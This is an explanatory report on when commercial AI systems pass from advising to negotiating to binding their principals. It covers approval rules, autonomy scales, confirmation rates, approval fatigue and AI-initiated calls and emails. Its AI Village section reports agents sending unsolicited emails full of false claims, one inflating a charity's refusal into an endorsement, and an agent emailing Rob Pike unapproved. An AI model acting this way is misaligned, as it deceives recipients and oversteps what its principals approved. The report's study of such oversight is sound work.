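# Thresholds between advisory, operational and transactional AI in commerce

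## What separates advisory, operational and transactional AI

Companies and consumers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to buy and sell. Some systems compare products, summarize reviews or draft a purchase order, and leave the rest to a person. Others write to suppliers, answer customers or bargain over a price. Others place orders, accept terms or pay without anyone checking the particular order first. The trade calls many of these systems "agents", but Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research literature in *Defining AI Agents* and found no widely accepted definition of the term. OpenAI's definition stresses tasks that a system accomplishes independently for a user, while Anthropic's stresses a language model's control over its own steps and tools, and a buyer cannot tell from either one whether a product can spend money.

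An advisory system informs, recommends or drafts, and a person decides and takes every consequential step. An operational system itself starts contact with outsiders, or makes and answers offers, but a person must still approve anything binding. A transactional system itself creates a commitment, without a person approving it at the time. A commitment is an act that leaves somebody owing money, goods, services or performance, such as an order, an acceptance or a payment. A threshold is the point at which a system, as deployed, passes from one stage to the next. These are working definitions, as no standard defines exactly these three stages.

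### An order for toner

The principal is the person or company the system acts for, and the counterparty is the outside person, company or agent the principal is dealing with. A system's stage depends on who starts contact with the counterparty, who chooses the next offer, and who performs the act that binds the principal.

Suppose a firm's software tracks the toner in its printers and detects that stock will run out in nine days. In an advisory setup, it sends the office manager a note recommending that she buy twenty cartridges, which cost $70 each from the usual supplier and $64 from a rival. Nothing is ordered unless she contacts a supplier, names the price and places the order herself. If the system also drafts an email for her, the setup is still advisory, because the draft has no effect until she sends it.

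Suppose the firm then gives the system a mailbox, and the system writes to three suppliers for quotations. That alone makes it operational. One supplier quotes $66. The system offers $60 for thirty cartridges, the supplier counters with $62, and the system shows the manager those terms. She reads them and clicks a button to send the order. The system is still operational whether she types the order herself or the software transmits it after her click, because she saw this order and could have refused it.

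Finally, the system becomes transactional when the firm lets it send any order below $2,000 by itself. It orders thirty cartridges at three in the morning, at $62 each for a total of $1,860, and the manager learns of the order from the invoice.

| Stage | Who starts contact | Who chooses the next offer | Who performs the binding act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | A person | A person | A person |
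| Operational | Usually the system | The system or a person | A person, or the system after a person approves that act |
| Transactional | The system or a person | The system or a person | The system, with no approval at the time |

A system does not have to go through these stages in order. Software that reorders from a catalog at list price never negotiates, and can go from advisory to transactional in one step. Whether a system is transactional depends only on the last column.

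If the system haggles and its message about thirty cartridges at $60 reads as a firm offer, a supplier who replies "agreed" may have closed a deal before the manager sees anything. To keep the system operational rather than transactional, the firm has to make the system's offers subject to approval and make sure suppliers know it.

### Approval, standing permission and later review

With contemporaneous approval, a person reviews and accepts the specific act just before it takes effect. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for deciding how much independence to give an AI system, includes a strict example set in a fictional bank. The client approves each payment in the bank's own interface, and the approval covers one account, payee, amount, currency and execution date. If the payee changes afterwards, the payment service must reject the payment and the client has to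 approve again.

Standing authorization is permission given in advance for any act that stays within stated limits. *The automation curve in agentic commerce*, an article setting out McKinsey's own scheme for retailers, gives the example of a shopper who tells the system to order groceries if they cost under $120 and arrive on Friday between 6 and 8 p.m. The shopper has agreed to any basket that fits the rule without seeing it first. Such permissions usually come with escalation, meaning the system stops and hands the decision to a person when a stated condition is met.

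Review afterwards means reading the log, the invoice or a sample of past orders. A reviewer can complain, cancel, claim a refund or tighten the rule for future orders.

Only contemporaneous approval lets a person review a particular act while they can still refuse it. Suppose the toner system orders thirty cartridges for a printer model that the firm will scrap next week. The order is under $2,000, so the standing limit allows it. The monthly review will find the order only after the cartridges have been delivered. The manager could have withdrawn the system's permission beforehand, but she didn't know this order was coming.

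A live veto comes close to an exception. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in software security, contrasts a level at which the machine waits for explicit approval of each action with one at which it acts within limits agreed in advance, while a person can halt it in real time and audits a sample of its actions later. That person can stop a particular action only if she is watching, notices it and reacts in time. If she does nothing, the action goes ahead, whereas an approval rule would block it. The veto is therefore of little use for an order sent at three in the morning, when probably no one is watching.

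Approval can also become outdated before an action takes effect. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a failure that the security organization OWASP calls workflow authorization drift. A procurement agent gets permission for a purchase workflow, the user's spending limit then falls, and the workflow continues under the old permission. Shajari's remedy is to number each version of the agent's authority. If an order is approved under version 41 and the limit falls while it is queued, version 42 applies and the gateway rejects the order. The prototype rejected such orders, but only in tests with a simulated broker. This risk is why the definition of contemporaneous approval includes the words "just before it takes effect".

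### Authority, and acts that are hard to undo

In law, someone who acts for another person, the principal, can bind them through actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is the permission the principal gave, in words or by implication. Apparent authority is the permission a counterparty can reasonably infer from the principal's words or conduct, whatever the principal's private instructions were. Both concepts developed around human agents, and how far they apply to software is a separate legal question.

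In the toner case, the $2,000 limit in the firm's settings marks where actual authority ends. Suppose that over a year the supplier receives a dozen orders from the same address, including some for $4,000 that the manager approved, and the firm pays every invoice. Then a fault lets the system send a $5,000 order without the firm's permission. The limit may restrict the system when it works properly, but it doesn't warn the supplier, who has never seen the settings and receives an order that looks like the earlier ones.

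Most technical work deals only with the principal's side. In Shajari's design, the principal declares a ceiling on what the agent may do. The agent's working authority can shrink below the ceiling and recover, but only the principal or another authorized process can raise the ceiling. This is close to a software form of actual authority, but it doesn't address what the supplier reasonably believes about the agent's authority.

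Reversibility is a separate matter. An act is reversible if the principal can get back to the earlier position without too much loss or effort. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, all at ExxonMobil, 2026) contrasts a coding agent's commits to a source-control repository, which are reversible, with the control commands an agent executes in a chemical process, which are not. McKinsey holds that consumers delegate when automation is reliable and reversible, and cites Subscribe & Save, Amazon's repeat-delivery program, which roughly 23 percent of Amazon's US customers were using in 2024. The figure shows that many people accept standing orders, but not that they do so because cancellation is easy.

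Acts often do not get harder to undo as a system moves from giving advice to placing orders. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents. Digital Watch's news summary of the study, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, reports that most actions were low-risk and reversible, and its example of the tiny irreversible fraction is a message to an external recipient. Software engineering dominated the sample, so the size of that fraction is a poor guide to commerce, where writing to outsiders is daily work, but the example still applies. A supplier may let a firm cancel a toner order free of charge before dispatch, but if the firm's system has told the supplier it would pay $62, the supplier will still know that. An operational system can therefore do lasting damage without placing an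 order, while a transactional system may do very little if its purchases are covered by a generous returns policy.

### The stage belongs to the deployment

These distinctions do not depend on which model the system runs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five versions of an agent that all have the same computer-using model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States). In the least autonomous version, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms and code. In the most autonomous, the agent plans, researches, analyzes and writes the whole report, and the user can only watch or switch it off. The paper concludes that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, and that autonomy does not simply follow from capability.

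Cuneo and colleagues observe that the same language model can support a read-only assistant or an agent with authority to change operational records, so testing the model cannot by itself justify either deployment. Zheng and colleagues provide a procedure for assessing capability and permission separately. Reviewers first rate a system's capability from C1 to C5, which sets an upper bound on its permission level. They then choose that level, from A1 to A5, by weighing impact, reversibility and accountability. The group applied this procedure to a working data-engineering agent at the company, rated its capability highly and deliberately gave it a lower level of permission. Organizations treat staff similarly when they require a manager's approval for a contract that an employee may be able to sign competently.

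A system can therefore cross a threshold without any change to its model. A trigger causes the crossing, and there are four kinds of trigger.

A technical trigger is a new credential or tool. The toner system became operational when somebody gave it a mailbox, and it could become transactional if somebody saved a supplier login and a company card in its settings. Feng and colleagues address this risk in a governance proposal. A third party would issue an autonomy certificate stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, and a change in the agent's tools or surroundings, such as a new tool that can manipulate a database, could void the certificate.

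An organizational trigger is a decision about people and procedure. For example, after a manager approves forty toner orders in a row without changing one, the finance department stops requiring approval. The Anthropic study offers some indirect evidence for this path. According to Digital Watch's summary, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gave the agent more autonomy as they came to trust it, but also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. A manager who no longer receives the orders can't intervene as those programmers did, because the manager doesn't see what the agent is doing.

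A legal trigger is a rule that gives the system's act an effect it did not have before, even if the software and the office routine stay the same. For example, if the firm signs a supply agreement that treats any message from its purchasing address as an order, an email that used to be an enquiry may now create a debt.

An accidental trigger is one that nobody intended. For example, a tester might leave live payment credentials in a trial setup, or a supplier might redesign its website and the button that used to request a quotation now submits an order.

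The difference matters for oversight because each kind of change shows up in a different place. Engineers will have a record of a new credential, and the finance department will have a record of a dropped approval step. A change in the law or on a supplier's website may leave no record inside the firm, so a firm that reassesses its AI only when it updates the software will miss it.

Systems can also return to a lower level of autonomy. Shajari describes a trading agent whose evaluation assumed ordinary market conditions. When a severe disruption makes that assumption false, the control system can move the agent from live trading to trading with mandatory human approval, or to recommendations only, even though its model, strategy and credentials are unchanged.

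### Where published scales drop approval

Researchers have graded automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment to SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation. Recent scales for AI agents also use levels, but people stop approving each action at quite different levels on different scales.

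Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the fourth level, approver, the agent contacts the user only when it meets an obstacle or needs a credential or sign-off on a consequential action. The user can list in advance which actions need approval. An order goes through without approval if it isn't on the list and the agent fails to recognize it as consequential. At the fifth level, the user cannot approve anything and has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

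McKinsey's scale has six levels, from 0 to 5, and is a consultancy's scheme, not a formal standard. Level 0 consists of subscriptions and scheduled refills, which long predate AI agents and ship without fresh approval. At level 1 the agent compares products. At level 2 it fills a basket, which the shopper approves or adjusts. At level 3 the shopper approves rules instead of baskets. Level 4 covers standing goals, such as keeping household essentials under $300 a month, and level 5 covers a market in which agents negotiate with one another. Shoppers therefore review each purchase at levels 1 and 2, but not at level 0 or level 3.

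*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, uses four levels. Level 0 is advisory, and people take all actions. At level 1, called supervised, the agent executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve only the exceptions. At level 2, the agent executes a broad range of transactions with periodic review, and at level 3 people set only goals and constraints. The survey also defines "co-pilot" systems, which need human confirmation, but there is no obvious level between 0 and 1 for a co-pilot that asks about every transaction.

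Shajari's levels A0 to A4 come closest to separating the three clearly. A0 only observes, A1 analyzes and proposes, A2 acts only after the required human approval, A3 acts by itself within bounds, and A4 can also delegate to other agents. Shajari wrote the levels for a trading profile and does not claim they are universal. The AI-GRACE scale has the same threshold as the one between A2 and A3. At its level 2, each consequential external action needs approval, while at level 3 the agent works within an approved mandate. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) has a similar threshold, but lets acts of low or moderate criticality cross it first.

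| Scale | Levels | Where approval of each act ends | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L1–L5 | Thins at L4, gone at L5 | Sign-off on selected acts at L4; logs and an off-switch at L5 |
| McKinsey (consultancy) | 0–5 | 3, and already at 0 for subscriptions | Rules, with escalation outside them |
| Mao and colleagues | 0–3 | 1 for pre-approved types, 2 for most | Limits and periodic review |
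| Shajari | A0–A4 | A3 | A bounded authority envelope |
| Cuneo and colleagues | 0–4 | 3 | A mandate, with escalation at its edges |
| Zheng and colleagues | A1–A5 | A4, or A3 where acts are reversible or have safeguards | Goals and constraints set beforehand |
| *The AAM/5C Model* | 0–4 | 3 for lesser acts, 4 for critical ones | Escalation outside the permitted domain |

The toner system with its $2,000 permission would be at level 1 in the survey by Mao and colleagues, level 3 in McKinsey's scheme and A3 in Shajari's. Two vendors advertising "level 1" and "level 3" may therefore be selling the same arrangement. The confusion arises partly because each group set out to measure something different. McKinsey states that its levels describe agents' technical capabilities, although its level 3 depends on what the shopper permits. Feng and colleagues measure the user's involvement in any task,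 whether a purchase or a bibliography.

Most of these scales also lack a separate level for a system that can contact outsiders but cannot yet commit its principal. McKinsey's scale reserves negotiation between agents for level 5, well after unreviewed purchases. Under AI-GRACE, an email to a supplier would need approval at level 2 only if the firm counts it as a consequential external action. The operational stage covers systems that cannot yet buy but can already quote prices, make promises, disclose information and annoy the people they contact.

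### The objection that autonomy is a continuum

One objection to any set of stages is that autonomy comes in degrees, which would make a line between operational and transactional systems arbitrary. Lassiter and Bent use "agenticness" to mean the degree to which a system shows the characteristics of an agent, and autonomy is only one of its five dimensions. Feng and colleagues describe user involvement as a spectrum from direct control to light supervision. McKinsey prefers the term "curve" to "ladder", chiefly because more automation is not always better, and expects approval to gradually become implicit for groceries and similar goods.

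The objection is right about whole systems, since a firm can move gradually from approving every order to approving one in a hundred. But the definition of the transactional stage applies to single acts, and a given order either goes to a person before it takes effect or it does not. Under a sample rule in Shajari's trading profile, orders up to $20,000 need no approval and larger ones need a human, while the example profile caps any order at $30,000. The same agent is therefore transactional for an order of $15,000, needs a person for one of $25,000, and may not place one of $35,000 at all.

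Some cases need a rule about what counts as review. A shopper who approves a basket of forty items has seen the seller, the goods and the price, so her approval covers the purchase even if she skimmed the list. Approving "groceries under $120" does not count as reviewing the purchase, because the shopper has seen none of the goods. Likewise, a person who approves a research plan or a negotiating strategy has not approved the resulting contract. Subscriptions are harder to classify. If the product and price stay fixed, the customer reviewed the commitment when she signed up, and later deliveries carry it out. If the seller may change the price or substitute the product, later deliveries begin to look like new purchases that nobody reviewed.

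The weakness of this reply is that prior review can be empty. Feng and colleagues worry about rubber-stamping, since users who lose interest take less care over what they approve. They also say that an agent that can earn revenue after one simple approval poses risks similar to those of an agent that needs none. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* tries to address this by requiring that approvers see the evidence and its uncertainty, and form their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. A manager buying toner would have to work out how many cartridges to buy before opening the proposal, and few managers will do that. If she approves forty orders in a minute, the system is still operational by definition, but her review offers little protection. She could still have refused any of those orders, though, which nobody can do once the firm removes the approval step.

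## Which actions an AI assistant must ask about before it acts

The office manager in the toner example has to approve only one kind of decision. A general-purpose assistant that can browse websites, fill in forms, send email and shop may take hundreds of steps to complete one task, most of them harmless. Its developer has to decide which steps it can take without asking, which it must ask about first, and which it must refuse to take.

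### What OpenAI and Anthropic stop for

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* explains that the company sorted both whole tasks and single steps for Operator, its early browsing agent, by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. ChatGPT agent, which added research and programming tools to Operator's browser, followed in July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained it to ask before finalizing any action that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email, and to refuse gambling, purchases of regulated goods and financial account transfers. When the agent was working in a logged-in email or bank account, a "watch mode" paused it if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

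OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build their own assistants, is more detailed. The user must take over for the last step of a password change and to get past a browser security warning or paywall. The assistant must ask immediately before it sends or posts anything to a third party, confirms a financial transaction, deletes data, changes who has access to something, or installs new software. Permission in the user's original request is enough for some other actions, such as logging in to a site the user named, uploading a file, or sharing particular sensitive data for a use the user has approved. Reading pages and comparing prices need no permission.

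Under these rules, an assistant told to "buy thirty cartridges" can find the cartridges and fill the basket, but it must ask the user at the checkout before completing the purchase, so it stays operational. Typing a card number or home address into a form already counts as sharing it, since a web page can capture text before anyone submits the form. Only the user's own instructions count as permission, so a statement on a seller's page that the buyer has already agreed to something doesn't authorize the assistant to act.

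The guide is advice, though, and developers can depart from it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trains its models to follow both a platform-wide policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that each developer can customize. Two shopping assistants built on the same model may therefore ask for confirmation before different actions.

Anthropic has different rules for Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets its Claude models operate a browser. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits purchases and other financial transactions, account creation, handling card or identity data, and permanent deletion, even if the user has permitted them. In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorizations or enter potentially sensitive information. Neither list includes sending an email or publishing a post.

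| Action | OpenAI's developer guide | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message or publish a post | Ask each time | Depends on the mode |
| Buy or pay | Ask each time | Refuse |
| Enter personal data in a form | Ask, unless the user approved that specific use | Ask; refuse card and identity data |
| Delete data | Ask each time | Refuse if permanent |
| Grant access or authorization | Ask each time | Ask each time |
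| Upload a file | Earlier permission is enough | Depends on the mode |

OpenAI's rules let an agent complete a purchase after the user clicks to approve it. Anthropic's rules bar the agent from making the purchase but may let it send a message that no person has read. Such a message could close a deal, as in the toner example, and Anthropic's guide does not make clear whether its ban on financial transactions covers that. Confirmation also establishes only that the user consents to a message, while separate rules on outbound contact determine whether the agent may contact the recipient at all.

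### How a confirmation works

Suppose an assistant has put thirty cartridges in a web shop's basket and is ready to order. In the arrangement that OpenAI documents for developers, the confirmation goes roughly like this:

1. The developer's application sends the model a screenshot, and the model returns a proposed action, such as a click on "Place order". Nothing has happened in the shop yet, because the application performs the clicks.
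2. Either the model or the application classifies the action as consequential. The model may recognize a purchase and ask a question instead of proposing the click, or the application may check every proposed action against rules the developer wrote.
3. The application pauses and keeps the browser session open, so the basket stays as it was.
4. The user sees the proposed action, its risk, and any data that would go to the shop.
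5. If the user agrees, the application performs the click and sends the model a new screenshot. If the user refuses, the application reports the refusal to the model, as in the sample code that OpenAI provides.

The page may change between the user's approval and the assistant's click. One of OpenAI's examples therefore checks the target again after approval and stops with an error if the button has moved. An assistant would need a similar check on the amount, since a shop could raise its price without moving the button.

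It also matters whether the model or a rule in the application classifies an action. A model can recognize a purchase button with an unfamiliar label, but it can also miss it. A rule always catches the actions its developer listed but misses any the developer did not foresee.

OpenAI advises developers to have the assistant ask for confirmation as late as possible. If it asks before it starts work, the user has to approve a purchase before anyone knows the price or the seller. One prompt can cover several risky steps if they are imminent and well defined, such as placing an order and emailing the receipt to the accounts department, but "any follow-up with the supplier" would be too vague to include.

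### How often the system asks when it should

OpenAI measures "confirmation recall", the percentage of cases needing confirmation in which the agent asked for it. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent scored 91.0 percent, while the two versions of Operator scored 90.8 and 92.1 percent. ChatGPT agent did better on critical actions, scoring 100 percent for payments and permission changes and 99.9 percent for high-stakes messages. OpenAI considers the 91.0 percent an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. Its staff also manually tested the agent on eight tasks where it could easily have leaked sensitive data, and the agent passed all eight.

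The figures for April 2026 are similar. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 on payments, 0.98 on high-stakes messages and 0.94 on confirmations in general. The three earlier models in the comparison scored 0.99 or 1.00 on payments and high-stakes messages, and between 0.91 and 0.94 on confirmations in general.

These scores come from OpenAI's own offline tests, and the company publishes them without the number of cases or a description of the websites. A perfect score is stronger evidence when there are more cases. A system that asks in all of 50 independent test cases could still have a true failure rate as high as about 6 percent, while 1,000 cases without a failure would lower that ceiling to about 0.3 percent.

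Recall also doesn't count unnecessary questions, so an assistant that asked before every click would score 100 percent and be useless. OpenAI does test for them, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among its tests for deceptive behavior. OpenAI also reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings, which is encouraging but doesn't show how often the model asks before acting.

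Refusals were less reliable than confirmations of payments. ChatGPT agent refused 97 percent of prohibited financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89 percent of high-stakes ones such as account transfers. The two Operator versions had refused 92 and 98 percent of the high-stakes tasks. A prohibition that depends on the model's training can therefore fail, so a firm that must never make a certain kind of payment should also withhold the credentials for it.

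### What removes the prompt

Users can switch off most prompts themselves. In Claude in Chrome, "Always allow actions on this site" lets Claude work on that website without asking each time, although it still asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorization. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use* page, choosing "Always allow" for an application lets Codex, the company's coding agent, open it in future tasks without asking, though Codex may still ask before a sensitive or disruptive action. A user may have only one task in mind when granting such permission, such as looking up a delivery date, but it also covers later tasks on the same site.

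One approval can also cover a whole workflow. In the classic version of the Chrome extension, Claude proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use and its approach. Once the user approves the plan, Claude carries it out and asks again only before certain sensitive actions or anything outside the plan. Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude in Chrome* also describes tasks that run daily, weekly, monthly or annually. The user sets up the task once and may not be present when it runs.

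Finally, the developer can change the default. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An October 22 update extends the default to most Claude apps on the same plans from the following week. In auto mode, an automated classifier labels each action Claude is about to take as safe or unsafe, and blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

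No person sees an act that only an automated check has reviewed, so even a strict check isn't contemporaneous approval. An employee who has never opened the settings may find that Claude now sends messages she used to approve, with only the classifier checking them first, though neither she nor her firm chose this. Anthropic's guide to the Chrome extension advises users to watch closely or return to manual approval for work involving money, important files or messages sent in their name, but users must notice for themselves when such work has begun.

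### What programmers do with the choice

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which drew on data from Claude Code and the company's public API, shows how people use such settings. Its approval figures come from interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and compare users with different levels of experience.

jc-aiwiki, a third-party summary of the study, gives the numbers. Full auto-approval, in which Claude runs without any manual approval, rose from about 20 percent among users with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40 percent among those with at least 750. The rate at which users interrupted Claude also rose, from 5 percent at around ten sessions to about 9 percent among experienced users. The median stretch of uninterrupted work was only about 45 seconds, while the very longest, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes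 between October 2025 and January 2026.

Growing trust is only one possible explanation for the rise in auto-approval. Claude Code required manual approval of each action by default at the time, and Anthropic notes that part of the rise may reflect people configuring the product to their preferences. People who disliked the tool also probably stopped using it before their 750th session, which would leave the enthusiasts in the experienced group.

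Because software work dominated the sample, the study can't show how often a buyer would let an agent order goods unseen. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but it is also about coding.

### The cost of asking

Suppose an assistant takes 500 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 4.2 hours. If only 4 percent of the actions reach outsiders and the assistant asks about those alone, the person would have 20 to review, which would take 10 minutes. Even a more careful review, at two minutes per action, would take only 40 minutes.

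The user could also get through the 500 prompts in 25 minutes by spending three seconds on each, but three seconds is too short to check a price, a quantity and a supplier.

Asking about only 20 actions works only if the assistant identifies the right 20. If GPT-5.5's general score of 0.94 held in this firm, the assistant would take about one outbound action a day that it should have asked about first. At the 0.98 score for high-stakes messages, the total would be about two in a five-day week. The firm would still need to check its log, but for a few missed actions rather than hundreds of routine ones.

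### Does frequent asking make approval empty?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to mean that users who are prompted often start approving requests without checking them. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. On its own, that figure is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

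Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. About 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Many people therefore respond to frequent prompts by turning them off.

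To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. Both the testers and the classifier allowed 110 commands, about one in ten.

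The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They missed roughly five in six even near the start, so fatigue within the session cannot account for most of the failure. The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, and a bad approval had no consequences for them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was testing whether auto mode could replace manual approval.

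Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

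Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission prompts. Some of those plan rejections must be matters of taste, as a user may prefer another approach, but they show that the same people don't approve everything they see. Plans also come up less often than commands and are easier to read. The evidence therefore supports the claim that people reviewing a stream of technical commands catch few dangerous ones, and fewer as the stream goes on, but not the broader claim that frequent prompts make approval meaningless.

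None of this evidence involves a purchase. A buyer may well do better than the testers, because an order shows a price and the money is hers or her employer's. But anyone who read the planted commands could see that they were dangerous, whereas a mistaken order usually looks normal. The prompt for thirty toner cartridges would show the right supplier, a fair price and a total under the limit. The manager would have to remember that the firm is about to scrap the printer to know to refuse it. A signed approval, like those the Agent Payments Protocol uses, could prove that she agreed to the order but not that she had thought about the printer.

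## Calls and emails that an AI system sends first

A confirmation prompt protects the user, who can refuse to send an email or pay for an order, but it does little for the recipient, who has no say in whether the message arrives. Once an assistant can write to strangers without anyone's approval, it has moved from the advisory to the operational stage, and its mistakes start to harm people who never agreed to its use.

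### Replies, follow-ups and first contact

An AI system starts a first contact itself only when it chooses both the recipient and the timing. If a toner supplier emails a firm to ask which printer model it has and the system answers, the system is replying to a conversation the supplier started. If a manager tells the system to write to the supplier on Friday unless the cartridges have arrived, she has chosen the recipient and the occasion, and the system only carries out her follow-up. But if the system detects that stock is low, finds three suppliers through a web search and writes to them that night, it has chosen both the recipients and the timing.

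An AI system can waste people's time even when it replies to a message rather than sending the first one. *My bot pen pal* (Jones, 2026) describes the responses Jones received after sending out *Nature*'s newsletter on AI and robotics. The longest and most thoughtful came from "Hector", a bot, often within seconds of an issue going out. Such replies can take up Jones's time because she makes a point of responding to thoughtful ones.

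In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reprints an unsolicited message he received from a sender that introduced itself as an autonomous instance of Claude. The sender said, perhaps falsely, that it had a server, a digital wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. Its three rules barred it from using its operator's identity, from forging documents or defeating identity checks, and from falsely claiming to be human, but they did not limit whom it could write to.

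Many systems fall between a follow-up and a first contact, because the user decides that somebody should be contacted and the system decides who.

### Google's calls to shops

Google demonstrated Duplex, its software for telephoning businesses, in May 2018. According to Fortune (2019), when a user asked for a table for four on Friday, Duplex tried online booking services first and phoned the restaurant only if those services had no slot. Google reported more than a million completed bookings in *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*, written after the pandemic began.

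A newer feature checks what shops have in stock. According to instructions that Google (2025) updated in July 2026, a user searches for a product "near me" and taps an option to have Google check whether a nearby shop has it. The user answers a few questions about the product and chooses to get the results by text, email or both. Google then calls the businesses it considers relevant. In a test described in Tom's Guide's *I couldn’t find a Labubu toy anywhere*, the form also included questions about when the reporter needed the toy and how far he or she would travel. The software identified itself to the shop as AI, and the reporter didn't have to listen in.

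The user approves the enquiry, but nobody approves the individual calls. The software needs only a phone line, a directory of businesses and the user's answers. Asking about stock doesn't commit anyone to buying anything. Booking an appointment is closer to a commitment, and for bookings Google confirms the details before it calls the business.

According to a Google help page for businesses, the company may also call to check opening hours or the stock of items in high demand. Google, rather than a customer, is the principal for these calls, and its system chooses which shop to call and when.

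According to the same page, Google monitors and records the calls, limits how often it calls for the same information, and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning. A shop can stop the calls by saying "Please stop calling my business" during one of them, or by changing a setting in its Google profile. Owners who know about the setting can use it before they get a first call.

Since 2019 Google has extended the calls from bookings to prices and stock. The three customer services are available only in the United States, and not in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska. The help page gives no reason for the exclusions. In 2019, when Duplex was also unavailable in some places, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google wanted to respect state and local laws and was working toward full coverage.

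### The AI Village emails

In AI Village, an experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, a group of AI agents has pursued open-ended goals in public view since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account with a working mailbox. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, reports in *How the AI Village works* that after announcing a goal, the staff usually send the agents only one to four steering messages a week. He describes the arrangements as of June 2026.

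The agents began sending many emails to outsiders in autumn 2025. Staff had told them to "reduce global poverty as much as you can", and one agent built a tool that screened people for benefits. A later goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. In November, Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* counted about 300 emails that four Claude agents had tried to send to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

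The false claims grew as the agents passed them along. Heifer International was the only charity that answered, and two of its representatives separately declined the tool. One agent told the others that the charity had "validated" it. Later emails presented Heifer as deploying the tool globally, although the agent that wrote this had a note of the rejection in its memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model in the same experiment, sent seven emails that Tekofsky judged truthful. That is too few to say much about the model, but it shows that access to email doesn't by itself make an agent send falsehoods.

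*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) uses a project's public logs to reconstruct how an AI agent emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, on Christmas Day. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, had the goal "Do random acts of kindness" and decided to thank well-known programmers. It found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. About six minutes after reporting that it had found the address, it had written and sent him a six-paragraph letter of appreciation. It had already written to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum that morning and was considering whom to thank next.

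No person approved the recipients, the text or the timing. The agent followed a strict checking procedure of its own, which included confirming that the email had gone out by checking that the count in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. This check did not establish whether Pike would want the email.

Pike responded with a furious public post. It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes AI Village's summary, which puts the total at hundreds of unsolicited emails and mentions complaints from van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov. The email to Pike had ended with a notice that he was interacting with an AI system, so a failure to disclose the AI did not cause the trouble. The signature did cause confusion by naming the model. Willison saw people blame Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

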